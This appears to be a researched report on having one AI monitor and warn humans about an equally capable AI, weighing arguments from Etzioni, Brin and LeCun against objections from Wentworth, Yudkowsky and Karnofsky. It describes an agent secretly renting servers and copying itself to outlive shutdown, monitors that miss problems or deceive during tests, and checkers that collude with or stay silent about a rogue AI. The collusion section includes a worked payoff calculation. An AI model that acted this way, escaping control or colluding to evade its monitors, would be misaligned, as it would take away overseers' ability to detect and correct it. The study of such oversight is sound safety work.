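# Using One AI to Detect and Warn Humans About Another of Equal Capability

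## What the proposal says and what has to go right

Using one AI to detect and warn humans about another is a proposal in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A second AI, about as able as the first, works out what the first is doing or could do, and tells people when it finds something dangerous. This report calls the second AI the checker, though some writers call it an antagonist, guardian or defensive AI. It calls the AI under examination the suspect system, whether or not that AI has done anything wrong. Equal capability means roughly the same skill at planning, hacking, persuasion and analysis, which are the tasks that matter in such a contest.

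An imaginary shipping company runs its computers with a capable AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself. The agent repairs software, moves data and orders extra computing power when traffic is heavy. A checker of equal skill reads the transcript, the record of the agent's actions and sometimes of its written reasoning. One night the agent rents servers that none of its tasks require and copies its own files onto them. The checker compares the rentals with the work the company assigned, finds no match, and messages the engineer on duty. It lists the rentals, explains that the agent could keep running on those servers after a shutdown, and recommends suspending the agent's access. The engineer finds the same rentals on the supplier's bill and suspends the agent.

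### Misaligned and rogue systems

The agent in this story need not have set out to harm anyone. A careless instruction can be enough to produce a misaligned AI, meaning one whose aims or dispositions differ from what its developers or users intended. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio imagines an AI that is told to fix climate change and designs a virus that kills much of humanity, because people were the main obstacle to the goal and nobody had spelled out what counted as harm. He compares this to corporations. Society wants useful goods from them, but the instruction they can follow is to maximise profit within the law, and they exploit the gaps between the two. Bengio also explains why a system with a harmless goal might grab resources. More computing power and more control over its surroundings help with almost any goal, so they tend to become goals along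 the way, and the rented servers would fit that pattern.

A rogue AI pursues aims its operators did not intend and acts against their wishes to do so, though definitions vary. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control and in ways their developers or users did not intend, and a rogue AI as the system responsible. Bengio defines a "potentially rogue AI" as one that could behave in ways catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity. A checker using Bengio's definition could report a system that has so far done nothing, whereas under Vermeer's a system becomes rogue only once it has slipped out of control, when a warning would come late.

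People disagree about how close such systems are. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the view that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The article also cites recent agents that acted autonomously and maliciously, in ways that resemble what people fear.

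### Why people want an equal

Human overseers have to imagine what a system might do before they can forbid it. In *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI*, Bomey and Sabin (2026) report that one AI executive compared this to a parent trying to stop a teenager from sneaking out at night. The parent rules out the doors, the garage and the windows, but the teenager builds a bulldozer and drives it through the wall. In the proposal's terms, the wall was a route, meaning a way for a rogue AI to gain power or cause serious harm, such as an unpatched software flaw. A checker capable of using such a route itself has at least some chance of thinking of it.

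Volume and speed are a second reason. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that relying heavily on human oversight is impractical and self-defeating, because people build agents to exceed human performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects AI monitors to work at the necessary scale with the flexible judgement that until now came only from human reviewers. Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) reports that many technology companies already use AI to oversee AI, and mentions studies suggesting that AI can outperform people at spotting vulnerabilities in models. The practice also has critics, including the researchers in that story, who founded a nonprofit to keep humans at the centre.

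A weaker program would be cheaper and perhaps easier to trust, but it may not understand what it reads. *Safety Cases* (2024) rates monitoring by "watchdog models" as highly practical today but only weak to moderate on scalability, because systems far beyond human ability would probably be hard to monitor. Human watchers face the same problem. Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, reports Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's view that AI will become harder for people to control as it gets smarter. A checker much stronger than the suspect system would understand more, but it would also be the more dangerous of the two.

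*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes saving compute by having a monitor that needs little of it read everything first and pass the most suspicious or unclear cases to a more capable one. The more capable monitor never reads what the first one judged to be ordinary work, so it can't catch problems the first one missed.

The two systems also have different advantages, even if they are equally capable. The suspect system already has its plan, if there is one, while the checker must infer it from traces. But the company can give the checker records, time and computing power that a rogue AI would have to steal.

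### Warning humans and fighting the rogue AI

A second AI could also attack the first. Vermeer examines this option for an extreme case, in which a rogue AI has spread or is about to spread worldwide and threatens human life on a large scale. One version is "hunter/killer AI", which would spread from machine to machine, find the rogue AI and delete it. Another is "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs.

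A hunter/killer AI would need the hacking skill to establish itself on new machines, enough strength to beat an adaptable opponent, and some assurance that people stay in control of it. Vermeer doubts that the last two are compatible, because a tightly controlled AI may lose to an unrestrained one, and an AI with enough freedom to win may itself become a problem. Dedicated data centres might make up for the restraints, since the rogue AI would have to rely on whatever machines it could break into. Vermeer considers tools of this kind more likely to work than a global internet shutdown or nuclear detonations in space meant to burn out electronics, but still calls them highly speculative.

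An AI needs less power to warn people about another AI than to stop it. The checker in the shipping company only has to read records and contact an engineer, not break into anything. This removes much, but not all, of Vermeer's conflict between strength and control, because a system that can recognise an attack can probably also carry one out. The drawback is that everything after the warning depends on people.

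Some designs do more than warn humans but stop short of having one AI fight the other. *Safety Cases* describes monitors that block an action before it takes effect, and others that let the action run and shut the system down once they identify it as harmful. A company could add either mechanism to a checker, but the proposal depends on the warning.

### Two different jobs

A checker can look for the routes that any rogue AI might use, or it can try to catch one particular system while it is misbehaving. Discussions often conflate these two tasks, but *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) lists proactive adversarial testing (attacking one's own systems to find their weak points) separately from real-time monitoring.

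Commercial products exist for both route-finding and catching. For route-finding, Bomey and Sabin mention a service from the security company Palo Alto Networks that uses AI models to find security flaws and recommend fixes. For catching, they describe a platform from the chipmaker Nvidia for monitoring AI agents and potentially quarantining them. Catching also includes the two hotlines in Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026), through which AI agents can report suspected misbehaviour by other agents.

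The jobs differ in how easily people can verify the checker's reports. If a checker reports a security flaw in the company's software, an engineer can test for it, whether or not the checker is generally honest. Fixing the flaw stops anyone from using it, including human criminals and the checker itself. A report that a certain agent is plotting something is harder to test, because it concerns the purpose behind actions that may look innocent one by one. Making such a report also requires access to that agent. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes examining a system's inputs and outputs, the hardware it runs on, and the computations inside the model.

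Finding routes and catching a rogue AI also differ in what counts as success. A rogue AI needs only one open route, so the AI looking for routes has to find nearly all the dangerous ones, and somebody has to close them. An AI trying to catch a rogue AI may need only one good catch, if it comes early enough.

### Early statements of the idea

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a similar idea. He worried that an AI built only to answer questions might slant its answers to serve a hidden agenda. Developers could build several such systems with slightly different code and information, and show people an answer only when all of them agreed. Bostrom offered this as a slight mitigation. The systems cross-check one another's answers, but unlike the AI in the proposal, none of them investigates another or raises an alarm.

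*Law Informs Code* (2022) quotes a fuller version from an article by Etzioni and Etzioni. They divide AI into operational programs, which do the work, and oversight programs, which they call "AI Guardians". The guardians interrogate, audit and supervise the operational programs to keep their decisions within the law. They add that guardians will have to become smarter as the operational programs improve, which comes close to requiring guardians of equal capability. Etzioni and Etzioni are concerned with legal compliance more than with AI trying to gain power, and their guardians enforce as well as report. The article is an early statement of the idea but may not be the first.

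RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) might seem a natural place to look for the proposal, since the study asks how an AI could actually wipe out humanity. Vermeer, who led the work, gives an account of it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, and no opposing AI figures in that account. What it does contain is a list of four things an AI would need:

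- an objective to cause extinction;
- control over the key physical systems, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade humans to help and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without human support.

Vermeer's team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. On that reading, a checker would target the third, concealment, by exposing the AI to people. The argument covers only extinction, and lesser disasters may need much less concealment.

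### Five conditions and their arithmetic

For the second job, catching a particular system, five things have to go right in order.

1. The checker has the information. The shipping company's checker could read the server orders. Had the agent used an account outside the record, there would have been nothing to find. Openly downloadable models are harder still, as RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* points out, because people can run and modify them with little oversight.
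2. The checker recognises the danger. Agents rent servers every day, and this rental has to stand out from the others.
3. The checker reports honestly. It might keep quiet because it is misaligned itself, or because of collusion, in which two AIs cooperate against the humans who meant one to check the other.
4. People believe the report. An engineer who has had a run of false alarms, warnings about systems that were doing nothing wrong, may close the message unread.
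5. People act in time. RAND finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response, and warns that containment may fail if an AI gains significant resources before anyone detects it. Researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

The last condition can fail even after a very obvious warning. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* recounts a strategy game in which well-known AI thinkers and government figures saw an AI go conspicuously rogue and shut it down internationally. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very smart AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The players lost largely because they agreed that such an AI would outmanoeuvre everyone, so the result reflects what informed people expect but does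 not show that they are right.

The chance of a catch is the product of five probabilities, each assuming the earlier conditions have held. If each probability is 0.9, the overall chance is about 59%, and if each is 0.8, it is about 33%. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. To reach 90% overall, each condition would have to hold about 98% of the time.

Improving the checker alone can raise the chance of success only so far, because the first three conditions concern the checker and its access, while the last two concern people. Even with a flawless, fully informed and honest checker, if people believe it with probability 0.8 and then act in time with probability 0.8, all five conditions are met only 64% of the time.

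Repeated chances to catch a rogue AI can help a great deal. The AI may have to take many risky steps, and a company may run several checkers. If the chain holds 33% of the time and there are ten independent chances, the probability that all ten fail is 0.67^10, or about 2%, which leaves about a 98% chance of at least one catch.

That result depends mostly on the chances being independent. If the same cause breaks the chain every time, ten chances are no better than one. *Governing AI Agents* warns that monitoring agents are susceptible to the same risks as the agents they monitor. Two systems with similar training may also make correlated errors, meaning mistakes on the same cases. The shared cause can also be human, such as a manager who ignores every warning on principle.

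The last column of the table is based on an assumed 30% risk of a flaw that defeats all ten chances. Otherwise the ten are independent, and the odds for a single chance are the same as in the second column.

| Probability of each condition | One chance | Ten independent chances | Ten chances, 30% risk of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59% | over 99% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 98% | 70% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 84% | 66% |
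| 0.5 | 3% | 27% | 26% |

With that shared flaw in play, no number of further chances lifts the result above 70%.

In the table, one catch in ten also counts as a success. That is fair when a rogue AI has to get through ten risky steps before it can do lasting harm. If any one of ten attempts would be enough to do that harm, people have to catch all ten, and even with a 59% chance of catching each one, the chance of that is about half of one percent.

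A company can get more for its money by using different checkers than by adding copies of the same one. If each checker has a 33% chance of catching a problem, two that fail independently have a 55% chance of at least one catch, while ten copies that always fail together still have a 33% chance.

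## The case for setting one AI against another

Checkers are more likely to fail independently if different people built them for different purposes. The best-known arguments for setting AI against AI rely on such differences. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni and his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, want AIs that inspect other AIs. The science fiction writer David Brin wants rival AIs to expose one another. Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but doesn't share their fears, expects defensive AIs to act as a police force.

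### Inspectors, rivals and police

Etzioni and Etzioni (2016), in *To Keep AI Safe — Use AI*, imagine a bank that uses a program to sort loan applications. The bank has told the program's designers to make it ignore race and proxies for race, such as postcodes. The program still turns down Black applicants whose credit scores match those of successful white applicants. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a learning program keeps changing as new data arrive, faster than a person can follow. The Etzionis want "AI guardians" that could work out whether the fault lay in the original design or in what the program learned later.

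*Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, also from 2016, describes several kinds of guardian. An interrogator would find out why one manufacturer's drones keep crashing. A monitor in a self-driving car would check whether the car had learned to speed by watching human drivers. A guardian need not be smarter than the system it watches, only capable enough to avoid being outwitted, much as a circuit breaker is simpler than the wiring of the house. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) had already suggested a similar process in the same magazine, one that watches a system and "intervenes or alerts" when its behaviour departs from the designer's intentions.

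Brin comes closer to the idea of using AIs of equal capability. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that the only thing that has ever restrained powerful people is competition under rules, in arenas such as markets, science, democracy, sports and courts. He expects that humans will soon be too slow to follow what AIs do, so he wants AIs "of relatively equal competitive strength" to denounce one another's misconduct. An AI whose report stopped something bad might earn more memory or computing power. Brin prefers this to regulation because nobody has to define every kind of misconduct beforehand, and because the watchers get smarter along with the AIs they watch. He repeated the argument in January 2026, in *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, again citing competition among lawyers, businesses and scientists.

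Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, reproduces a Facebook post that LeCun labelled as not really serious. LeCun wrote that if someone built a malevolent general AI, people could build a narrow one whose only purpose was to destroy it. With equal computing resources, the narrow AI would win because the other would have to spend some of its resources on taking over the world. By 2019, in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he was making the argument without that label, writing that the narrow AI "will win every time".

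AISafety.info's *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* credits LeCun and others with the idea of "more powerful" defensive AIs, but LeCun has often asked for less. In 2019 he required only that the defender have similar computing resources, and in a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he spoke of an assistant at least as smart as the attacker. He also argues that many people will build AI systems, some will make theirs controllable, and they can use the good ones against any that go rogue.

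### The argument step by step

Put together, the three cases amount to one argument with four premises:

1. Capable AI systems will exist whatever any one company or government decides.
2. These systems will not all pursue the same aim.
3. An AI opposed to a rogue AI would have both the skill to notice what it was doing and a reason to look.
4. People will keep enough power over AIs to reward the ones that help.

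If all of this is true, a rogue AI must account for opposing AIs that could recognise its plans and would gain from revealing them.

Brin gives the fullest defense of the claim that capable systems will exist anyway. In Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, an excerpt from his 2026 book, he argues that scientists' 1975 agreement to pause genetic engineering research worked because the important players were few, known and transparent, and their governments took part. He finds none of those conditions in AI, where companies expect trillions in profits and other developers work in secret. The Etzionis take the spread of AI for granted.

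LeCun needs a stronger assumption, because his defence fails if one system leaps far ahead of the rest. He told Fridman that this won't happen, since news of a breakthrough travels quickly and knowing that something is possible is often enough to get others to do it. His example was AlphaGo, the program that beat top players at the board game Go, which he said others reproduced within three months. He argued along similar lines in Seoul in October 2026, saying that AI advances gradually in many fields and that no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). LeCun therefore predicts equal capability, whereas Brin thinks people have to arrange it.

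They also disagree about whether AIs will have different aims. The Etzionis expect variety to arise on its own, because many parties will design AI, just as many write software. Brin thinks people usually imagine AI as run by a few giant institutions, copying itself everywhere, or merging into a single entity, which he compares to feudalism, chaos and despotism respectively. None of these would supply the separate rivals he wants, so he proposes a way to create them. Each AI above a certain level of ability would keep a "soul kernel", an identifying core stored in a specific piece of hardware. Customers and other AIs could query it and refuse to deal with any system that had none.

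According to Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), Brin still considers current models "amorphous" and wants a unique digital licence for every agent. Some of LeCun's recent remarks support that doubt. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that in June 2026 he called the AI industry a monoculture in which every lab poaches the same engineers and chases the same benchmarks. He was criticising the industry's research strategy, not its safety, but if he is right, models from competing companies may be more alike than they seem and may overlook the same things. LeCun's remedy, in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, is open-source AI, which would let people around the world build assistants with different languages, cultures and values.

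### Skill and motive

Computer security offers some evidence that an AI defender can be as skilled as an attacker. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, Schneier expects attackers and defenders to use the same capabilities. He reports that Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Finding vulnerabilities is a different task from catching a system that hides its purpose.

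It also fits poorly with LeCun's rule that specialised machines always beat general ones, since Mythos is a general-purpose model. In 2016 he illustrated the rule with a $30 toy that beats people at chess. Chess has a fixed board and rules, but a rogue AI could switch from hacking to persuading an employee, and an opponent that understood only hacking would then lose track of it. His point about divided effort still holds, because a checker can spend all its time on one suspect system.

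Brin differs most from the others on what would motivate one AI to inspect another. In Quartz's *Ethics bots could soothe fears about AI taking control of humanity*, the Etzionis write that AI has no intentions or motivations unless humans program them in. Their guardians inspect other programs because they are assigned to, and LeCun's defensive AI also pursues the objective its builders chose. If training goes wrong, these AIs may lack the motive to inspect others.

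Brin's rewards could work even on an AI with aims its developers never intended, as long as it wanted computing power. Many probably would, if Bengio is right that computing power helps with almost any goal. But each reward makes the informer more powerful. After enough rewards, the most successful informer would be more capable than its rivals, which might then be unable to check it. Brin does not say how he would prevent this, but one way would be to limit the total reward any one AI can receive.

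LeCun's claims are mostly about machines that do not exist yet. Brown University (2026) reports his view that almost none of today's agentic systems can predict the outcomes of their actions. He also told Fridman that people are right to object that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are not controllable. He expects people to control a different kind of AI, which would choose its answers by optimising an objective with built-in limits, such as obeying humans unless that would hurt others. So his confidence in that design does not justify trusting a checker built from a current language model.

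### Who has the last word

In *To Keep AI Safe — Use AI*, the Etzionis acknowledge that the guardians themselves need guarding, and that no one seems to have found a satisfactory way to do it. They propose dividing power among the guardians so that no AI is all-powerful, and giving the final say to "the people subject to software".

They answer differently in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, where ultimate authority belongs to the people who build and use the technology, because they are responsible for it. Every system also has an off switch. In the bank case, the loan applicants could overrule a guardian that cleared the program under the first answer, while under the second the bank and the designers would have that power, and they might prefer to hear that nothing was wrong. Neither article explains how the public would exercise its final say. Another suggestion,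 which the Washington Free Beacon's *Experts* attributes to an analyst named Watney, is to publish the guardians' inputs and functions so that outsiders can check them.

In the 2019 debate, LeCun argued that AI would be easier to control than people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while laws and education shape human behaviour from outside. If an AI became clever enough to prevent this, he would have an equally powerful AI set the objectives. He compared this second AI to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one program, the generator, produces fake data such as images, and another, the discriminator, tries to tell it from real data. Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against an unchanging one ends up producing a single kind of output. A checker that never changes could have the same weakness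 if developers trained the suspect system against it.

LeCun's case also assumes competent engineers. In 2019 he asked why anyone would be stupid enough to build a car without brakes. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about recent incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun called them "totally preventable" and blamed poor oversight and "horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. That diagnosis may well be right, but it makes his assumption of competence harder to accept, because companies that design sandboxes badly could also build a poor defensive AI.

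### Where they mean active defence

All three cases go beyond warning people. The Etzionis' "enforcer" comes closest to the proposal. If hackers kept breaking into a military contractor's computers, the enforcer would first alert the contractor. It would tell the contractor's clients or suspend the contractor's clearance only if the contractor ignored the alerts. In their other article, however, guardians shut down programs in extreme cases, including malware in the power grid that rewrites itself to avoid detection.

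Brin mostly writes about whistle-blowing, but he also wants AIs that manipulate the public to be "detected, denounced, and neutralized" by other AIs with the same skills. His 2026 call for "white hat" AI to fight bad actors is also a call for active defence.

LeCun nearly always means active defence. In the debate, the neuroscientist Tony Zador, who had written an article with LeCun, proposed "protector robots" at least as well armed as the robots they guarded against. The computer scientist Stuart Russell found this terrifying, and Bengio understood the worry to be that armed defenders could also have the wrong values. LeCun answered that defensive AIs would be more like police than an army and would have authority only over AI systems.

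Even LeCun's mildest example gives humans little warning. He told Fridman that a personal AI assistant would screen out manipulative AIs the way a spam filter screens out junk mail, so the user would never see their messages. That may protect the user, but nobody would learn of the attack unless the assistant reported it.

LeCun's closest thing to practical evidence comes from spam filtering and content moderation. At Davos in January 2025, he said that the share of hate speech AI removed automatically on Meta's networks rose from 20–25% in late 2017 to 96% five years later. He added that the systems probably also removed a lot of acceptable content, and that Meta was changing the thresholds. The figures show that automatic detection can improve very quickly. But a moderation system processes huge numbers of posts and can learn from its mistakes, and most people who write the posts aren't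 trying to evade it. A rogue AI might try to evade its checker, and the first one the checker missed could do irreversible damage.

### Courts, markets and science

Brin's case relies heavily on the comparison with human institutions, and the Etzionis' case relies on it partly. Rivalry brings out the truth in these institutions, but only under certain conditions. A defence lawyer looks for flaws in the prosecution's case because finding one may free the client. A witness who lies risks prison. The judge can also look at bank records and fingerprints, which don't depend on either side's word. Similarly, a scientist can build a reputation by refuting a rival, fraud can end a career, and other laboratories can repeat the experiment.

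Separate interests are the easiest of these conditions to lose. In the 2019 debate, Bengio mentioned companies that lied to sell cigarettes. Those companies competed fiercely for customers, but they all gained from hiding the harm, so competition was a poor way to expose it. The Etzionis recognise the general danger when they write that markets and politics need laws against collusion and concentrated power. AIs could be in the cigarette makers' position if each would lose freedom or computing power once people learned what AIs could do.

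Copies of one model have no separate interests by default. Models from different companies are better suited to checking each other, because a company would benefit from exposing a competitor's dangerous AI, but a company's model does not automatically share that interest. A company that uses its own checker on its own product may even prefer that problems go unreported.

Brin's blog contains a small example of one company's AI criticising another's. In March 2026 he posted ChatGPT's review of his book in *ChatGPT attempts to summarize and review my new book 'ailien minds!'*, warning that current models tend to flatter. Days later he published a critique of ChatGPT's review by Anthropic's Claude, in which he found almost none of the "blatant flattery". Claude needed no reward to criticise a competitor's work, but it also had nothing to lose by doing so, and ChatGPT was not hiding anything.

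Penalties for lying would need new arrangements. A lawyer who deceives a court can lose the right to practise because a lawyer has a lasting identity. Developers can copy, retrain or delete an AI, so it is unclear what a punishment would apply to, or whether the AI would care. Brin's soul kernel is meant to solve this. An AI that lost its kernel after a legal judgment would have to find another trusted host or return as a plausibly improved version. Rewarding only reports that stop something bad would also discourage invented accusations. Someone would still have to decide which accusations are true, and Brin declines to design a court for that.

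AIs already come closer to meeting the condition of outside evidence than any of the others. Computers keep logs, suppliers send bills, and engineers can test reported software flaws. This evidence can establish that an agent rented a server. It is much less useful for establishing why, and if the only other evidence is what two AIs say about each other, a human judge has no records to check their explanations against.

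## The case against relying on it

If people can judge an AI's purpose only by asking another AI, they have no easy way to tell when the second AI has failed. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), bases a well-known objection on this weakness. *Godzilla Strategies* (Wentworth, 2022) borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, in which relying on software to correct hardware errors is like asking Godzilla to protect Japan from Mega-Godzilla. Wentworth applies the joke to plans in which one AI oversees another, two AIs debate, or a partly trusted AI helps build the next one. He deliberately kept the essay short and left much of the argument to the comments, where software engineers and others disagreed.

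### Failures that look like silence

Wentworth calls such plans brittle, meaning that one unexpected problem is enough to ruin them. Every plan runs into unexpected problems, but people can often notice and correct them. Here they can't, because they brought in the second AI to notice what they would miss. The shipping company's checker sends no message both when nothing is wrong and when the agent has rented servers that the checker has overlooked, so the engineer can't tell which has happened.

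The engineer could stage a fake theft of the agent's files to see whether the checker reports it. But this tests only the tricks people have thought of, and the company wanted an equally capable checker partly to find tricks they hadn't. The checker might also behave differently during tests. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that an AI with enough strategic awareness can choose its visible behaviour to deceive people, including about how capable it is. His claim is about AIs in general, so it applies to the checker as much as to the agent it monitors.

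Wentworth also distrusts the usual defence of these plans, which is to list the known problems and answer each one. He imagines a mayor of Tokyo whose researchers have a safeguard for every danger the mayor can think of. He argues that the mayor should still refuse, because the plan will fail in some way that nobody listed. One commenter replied that this reasoning would rule out any plan, just as one could reject every aeroplane because it might fall from the sky. Wentworth answered that whether to reject a plan depends on how well people understand what they are trying to control. If they knew in detail what enrages Godzilla, what calms him and how tests on small lizards carry over to him, they would have other options when something went wrong. His objection is therefore less absolute than the story suggests, and would weaken as people learned more about how their checkers work.

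People can catch many false alarms by comparing a report with outside records such as the supplier's bill, but a danger the checker misses stays hidden.

### An alarm and nothing else

One commenter proposed a checker whose only output is a single bit that either shuts the other AI down or leaves it running. If the checker misses a rogue AI, people are no worse off than they would have been without it, and their other safeguards may still work. If it catches one, they survive the attempt and can study what went wrong. In practice, the commenter would use several checkers, each giving a worry level between 0 and 1. A very high level from one checker, or moderate levels from several, would trigger a shutdown.

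Wentworth had already rejected the general claim that Godzilla fighting Mega-Godzilla is better than Mega-Godzilla alone, "because Tokyo still gets destroyed". He argued that people should judge the plan by what happens once it fails. Another commenter objected that this considers only the worst case. A checker that stopped one rogue AI in five would still improve the odds, even if the other four cases were as bad as before. The commenter is right, provided that the checker takes few resources and does not change how people behave.

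However, a one-bit alarm would have left the shipping company's engineer to search the night's records without the explanation that showed where to look. Longer messages are more useful, but they give a misaligned checker more room to mislead. As a compromise, a company could let the checker point to particular records without explaining what they mean.

### The regress

If people knew how to build a trustworthy checker, they could build the working AI the same way and would not need a checker. Otherwise, they need a third AI to watch the checker, then a fourth to watch the third. Wentworth argues similarly that when one AI builds another, anyone with a better way to detect misalignment in the new AI would already have used it on the AI that built it.

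A commenter replied that the parent could pass a test that the child fails, because the parent may be trustworthy but not very able, while the child is able but misaligned. That helps if the checker is weak, but an equally capable checker raises many of the same doubts as the AI it watches. Its job is smaller, though, and another commenter pointed out that engineers can make a component with a narrow task more reliable than the one it monitors. The shipping company's checker only reads records and sends messages, so the company can deny it the powers that would make its misbehaviour most dangerous, but it could still lie or keep quiet.

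A better answer to the regress is that the checker does not have to be fully trustworthy. Suppose each of two AIs has a 10% chance of being misaligned. The chance that both are misaligned is 1% if the causes are unrelated, but 10% if they share every cause, in which case the checker gives no protection against a misaligned suspect system. The regress is therefore a strong objection to a checker built just like the suspect system, but a weaker one if the two are likely to fail for different reasons, which researchers can measure.

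Another suggestion in the comments was to start with an AI of roughly human ability, which people can understand, and have each AI control a slightly stronger one. Wentworth thought that a chain of a hundred AIs would only make failure more likely. If each link independently had a 99% chance of holding, the chain would hold about 37% of the time. The proposed remedy was many interlinked chains, so that people could survive a broken link, but this works only if the chains don't all break for the same reason.

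Weaker AIs are easier to trust, but they may not help enough. *Utilizing AI for Alignment* summarises a 2022 conversation in which Wentworth, speaking off the cuff, discussed AI research assistants with Eli. Eli thought that AIs too weak to be frightening could contribute half of the productivity in alignment research, doubling the total. Wentworth replied that people would either solve the problem anyway or miss by more than a factor of ten. Eli did not rule out a 90% contribution, a tenfold increase. Wentworth does not count research assistants as a Godzilla strategy, because humans stay involved, but AI checkers face a similar trade-off between trust and usefulness.

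### Deals between AIs

A checker could also notice every problem and still stay silent. Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently intelligent AIs would cooperate and leave humans out, even if they wanted different things. In his example, an AI that secretly wants to make staples designs microscopic machines, and an AI that secretly wants to make paperclips checks the design. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets the design through. If the checker can verify that commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, both AIs gain by deceiving people. Humans cannot join such agreements because they cannot reason reliably about the code.

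Two AIs can collude without sharing a goal, as long as the deal leaves each of them better off. To use invented numbers, suppose a checker values control of the whole future at 1, the reward for an honest report at 0.1, and a failed plot at 0. The other AI offers it half the future for staying silent about a plot with a 30% chance of success. Silence is then worth 0.15, so the checker stays quiet. If other safeguards cut the chance of success to 10%, silence is worth only 0.05, and the checker reports the plot. Silence would also be worth less if the checker doubted that the other AI would keep its promise. People could therefore influence the checker's choice while they still control the rewards and the other safeguards.

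Yudkowsky says that human-level AIs could not make a deal that depends on verifying commitments in this way. An equally capable checker might therefore work for a time. But two AIs that improve together could both become able to make such deals, possibly without people noticing. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, replies that careful design can make collusion difficult.

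GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky writes in Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* that AIs with different goals could possibly keep one another in balance, but that counting on it "would make me very nervous". AIs from different developers might end up with the same dangerous aim because their training was similar, leaving them little to disagree about. AIs with different aims might still join forces against humanity and then divide the world, since they might find it easier to verify and enforce agreements with each other than with people. *A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* argues that AIs misaligned with humanity would ally even if they were also misaligned with one another.

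In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky warns that AI auditors might best serve their own unintended aims by not telling humans about the most important problems. Checks between AIs could also work well at first and break down as the systems became more capable. He also describes a more hopeful possibility. An AI that wants power might keep a software flaw secret until it could use it, but an AI rewarded only for finding and fixing flaws has more to gain by revealing the flaw at once, especially if another AI might report it first.

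### Dividing the same capability

A commenter replied to Wentworth that the story of the two monsters counts them wrongly, because the choice is between having one monster A plus one monster B and having either two copies of A or one A of double size. The total capability is the same, but with A and B, people can repeatedly reward whichever is more helpful. Like Brin, the commenter expects competition to restrain the powerful. Weaker parties often do better when stronger ones compete for their favour, as small states do when several superpowers want them as allies.

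The argument about totals assumes a fixed budget. A company could move computing power from its agent to a different AI that checks the agent. But if the company keeps the agent at full size and buys a checker as well, it has more AI than before.

Wentworth replied that humans would matter about as much as an annoying fly in a fight between Godzillas. The AIs would gain too little from human help to bother avoiding harm to humans. He thought that even human-level AIs could soon be that powerful relative to humans, because a trained AI is easy to copy. Another commenter added that competition among the powerful can lead them to exploit the weak more ruthlessly, depending on whether the weak can choose between them.

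Wentworth and the commenter could both be right at different times. AIs have a reason to compete for human approval while people own the data centres and can switch systems off, but they lose that reason once they no longer need people. A checker could help keep humans in the stronger position, but only if it warned them before they lost it.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Several engineers objected to Mickens's joke itself, because modern computing depends on software and spare hardware to correct hardware errors. One worked for a company that had sold billions of dollars' worth of products that rely on such methods. Many servers have memory that can correct one wrong bit and detect two. Engineers also run the same program on three computers and compare the results. If each computer is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, two or more are wrong at once only about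 0.03% of the time.

Wentworth replied that engineers who store data can use information theory, developed by Claude Shannon and Richard Hamming, to prove which errors a code will catch and how much extra data it needs. He would be much more optimistic about having one AI oversee another if alignment had an equally solid theory. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives little reason to think this gap has closed, since it argues that solving alignment could still be as hard as the Apollo programme.

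Another commenter on *Godzilla Strategies* distinguished safety engineering, which deals mostly with random faults, from security, which deals with opponents. Checksums, short codes calculated from a file, reveal accidental damage but do not stop someone from changing the file on purpose. Even without an opponent, hard drives from the same batch tend to fail together. A rogue AI could look for cases that all its checkers miss, so the 0.03% figure for the three computers would not apply.

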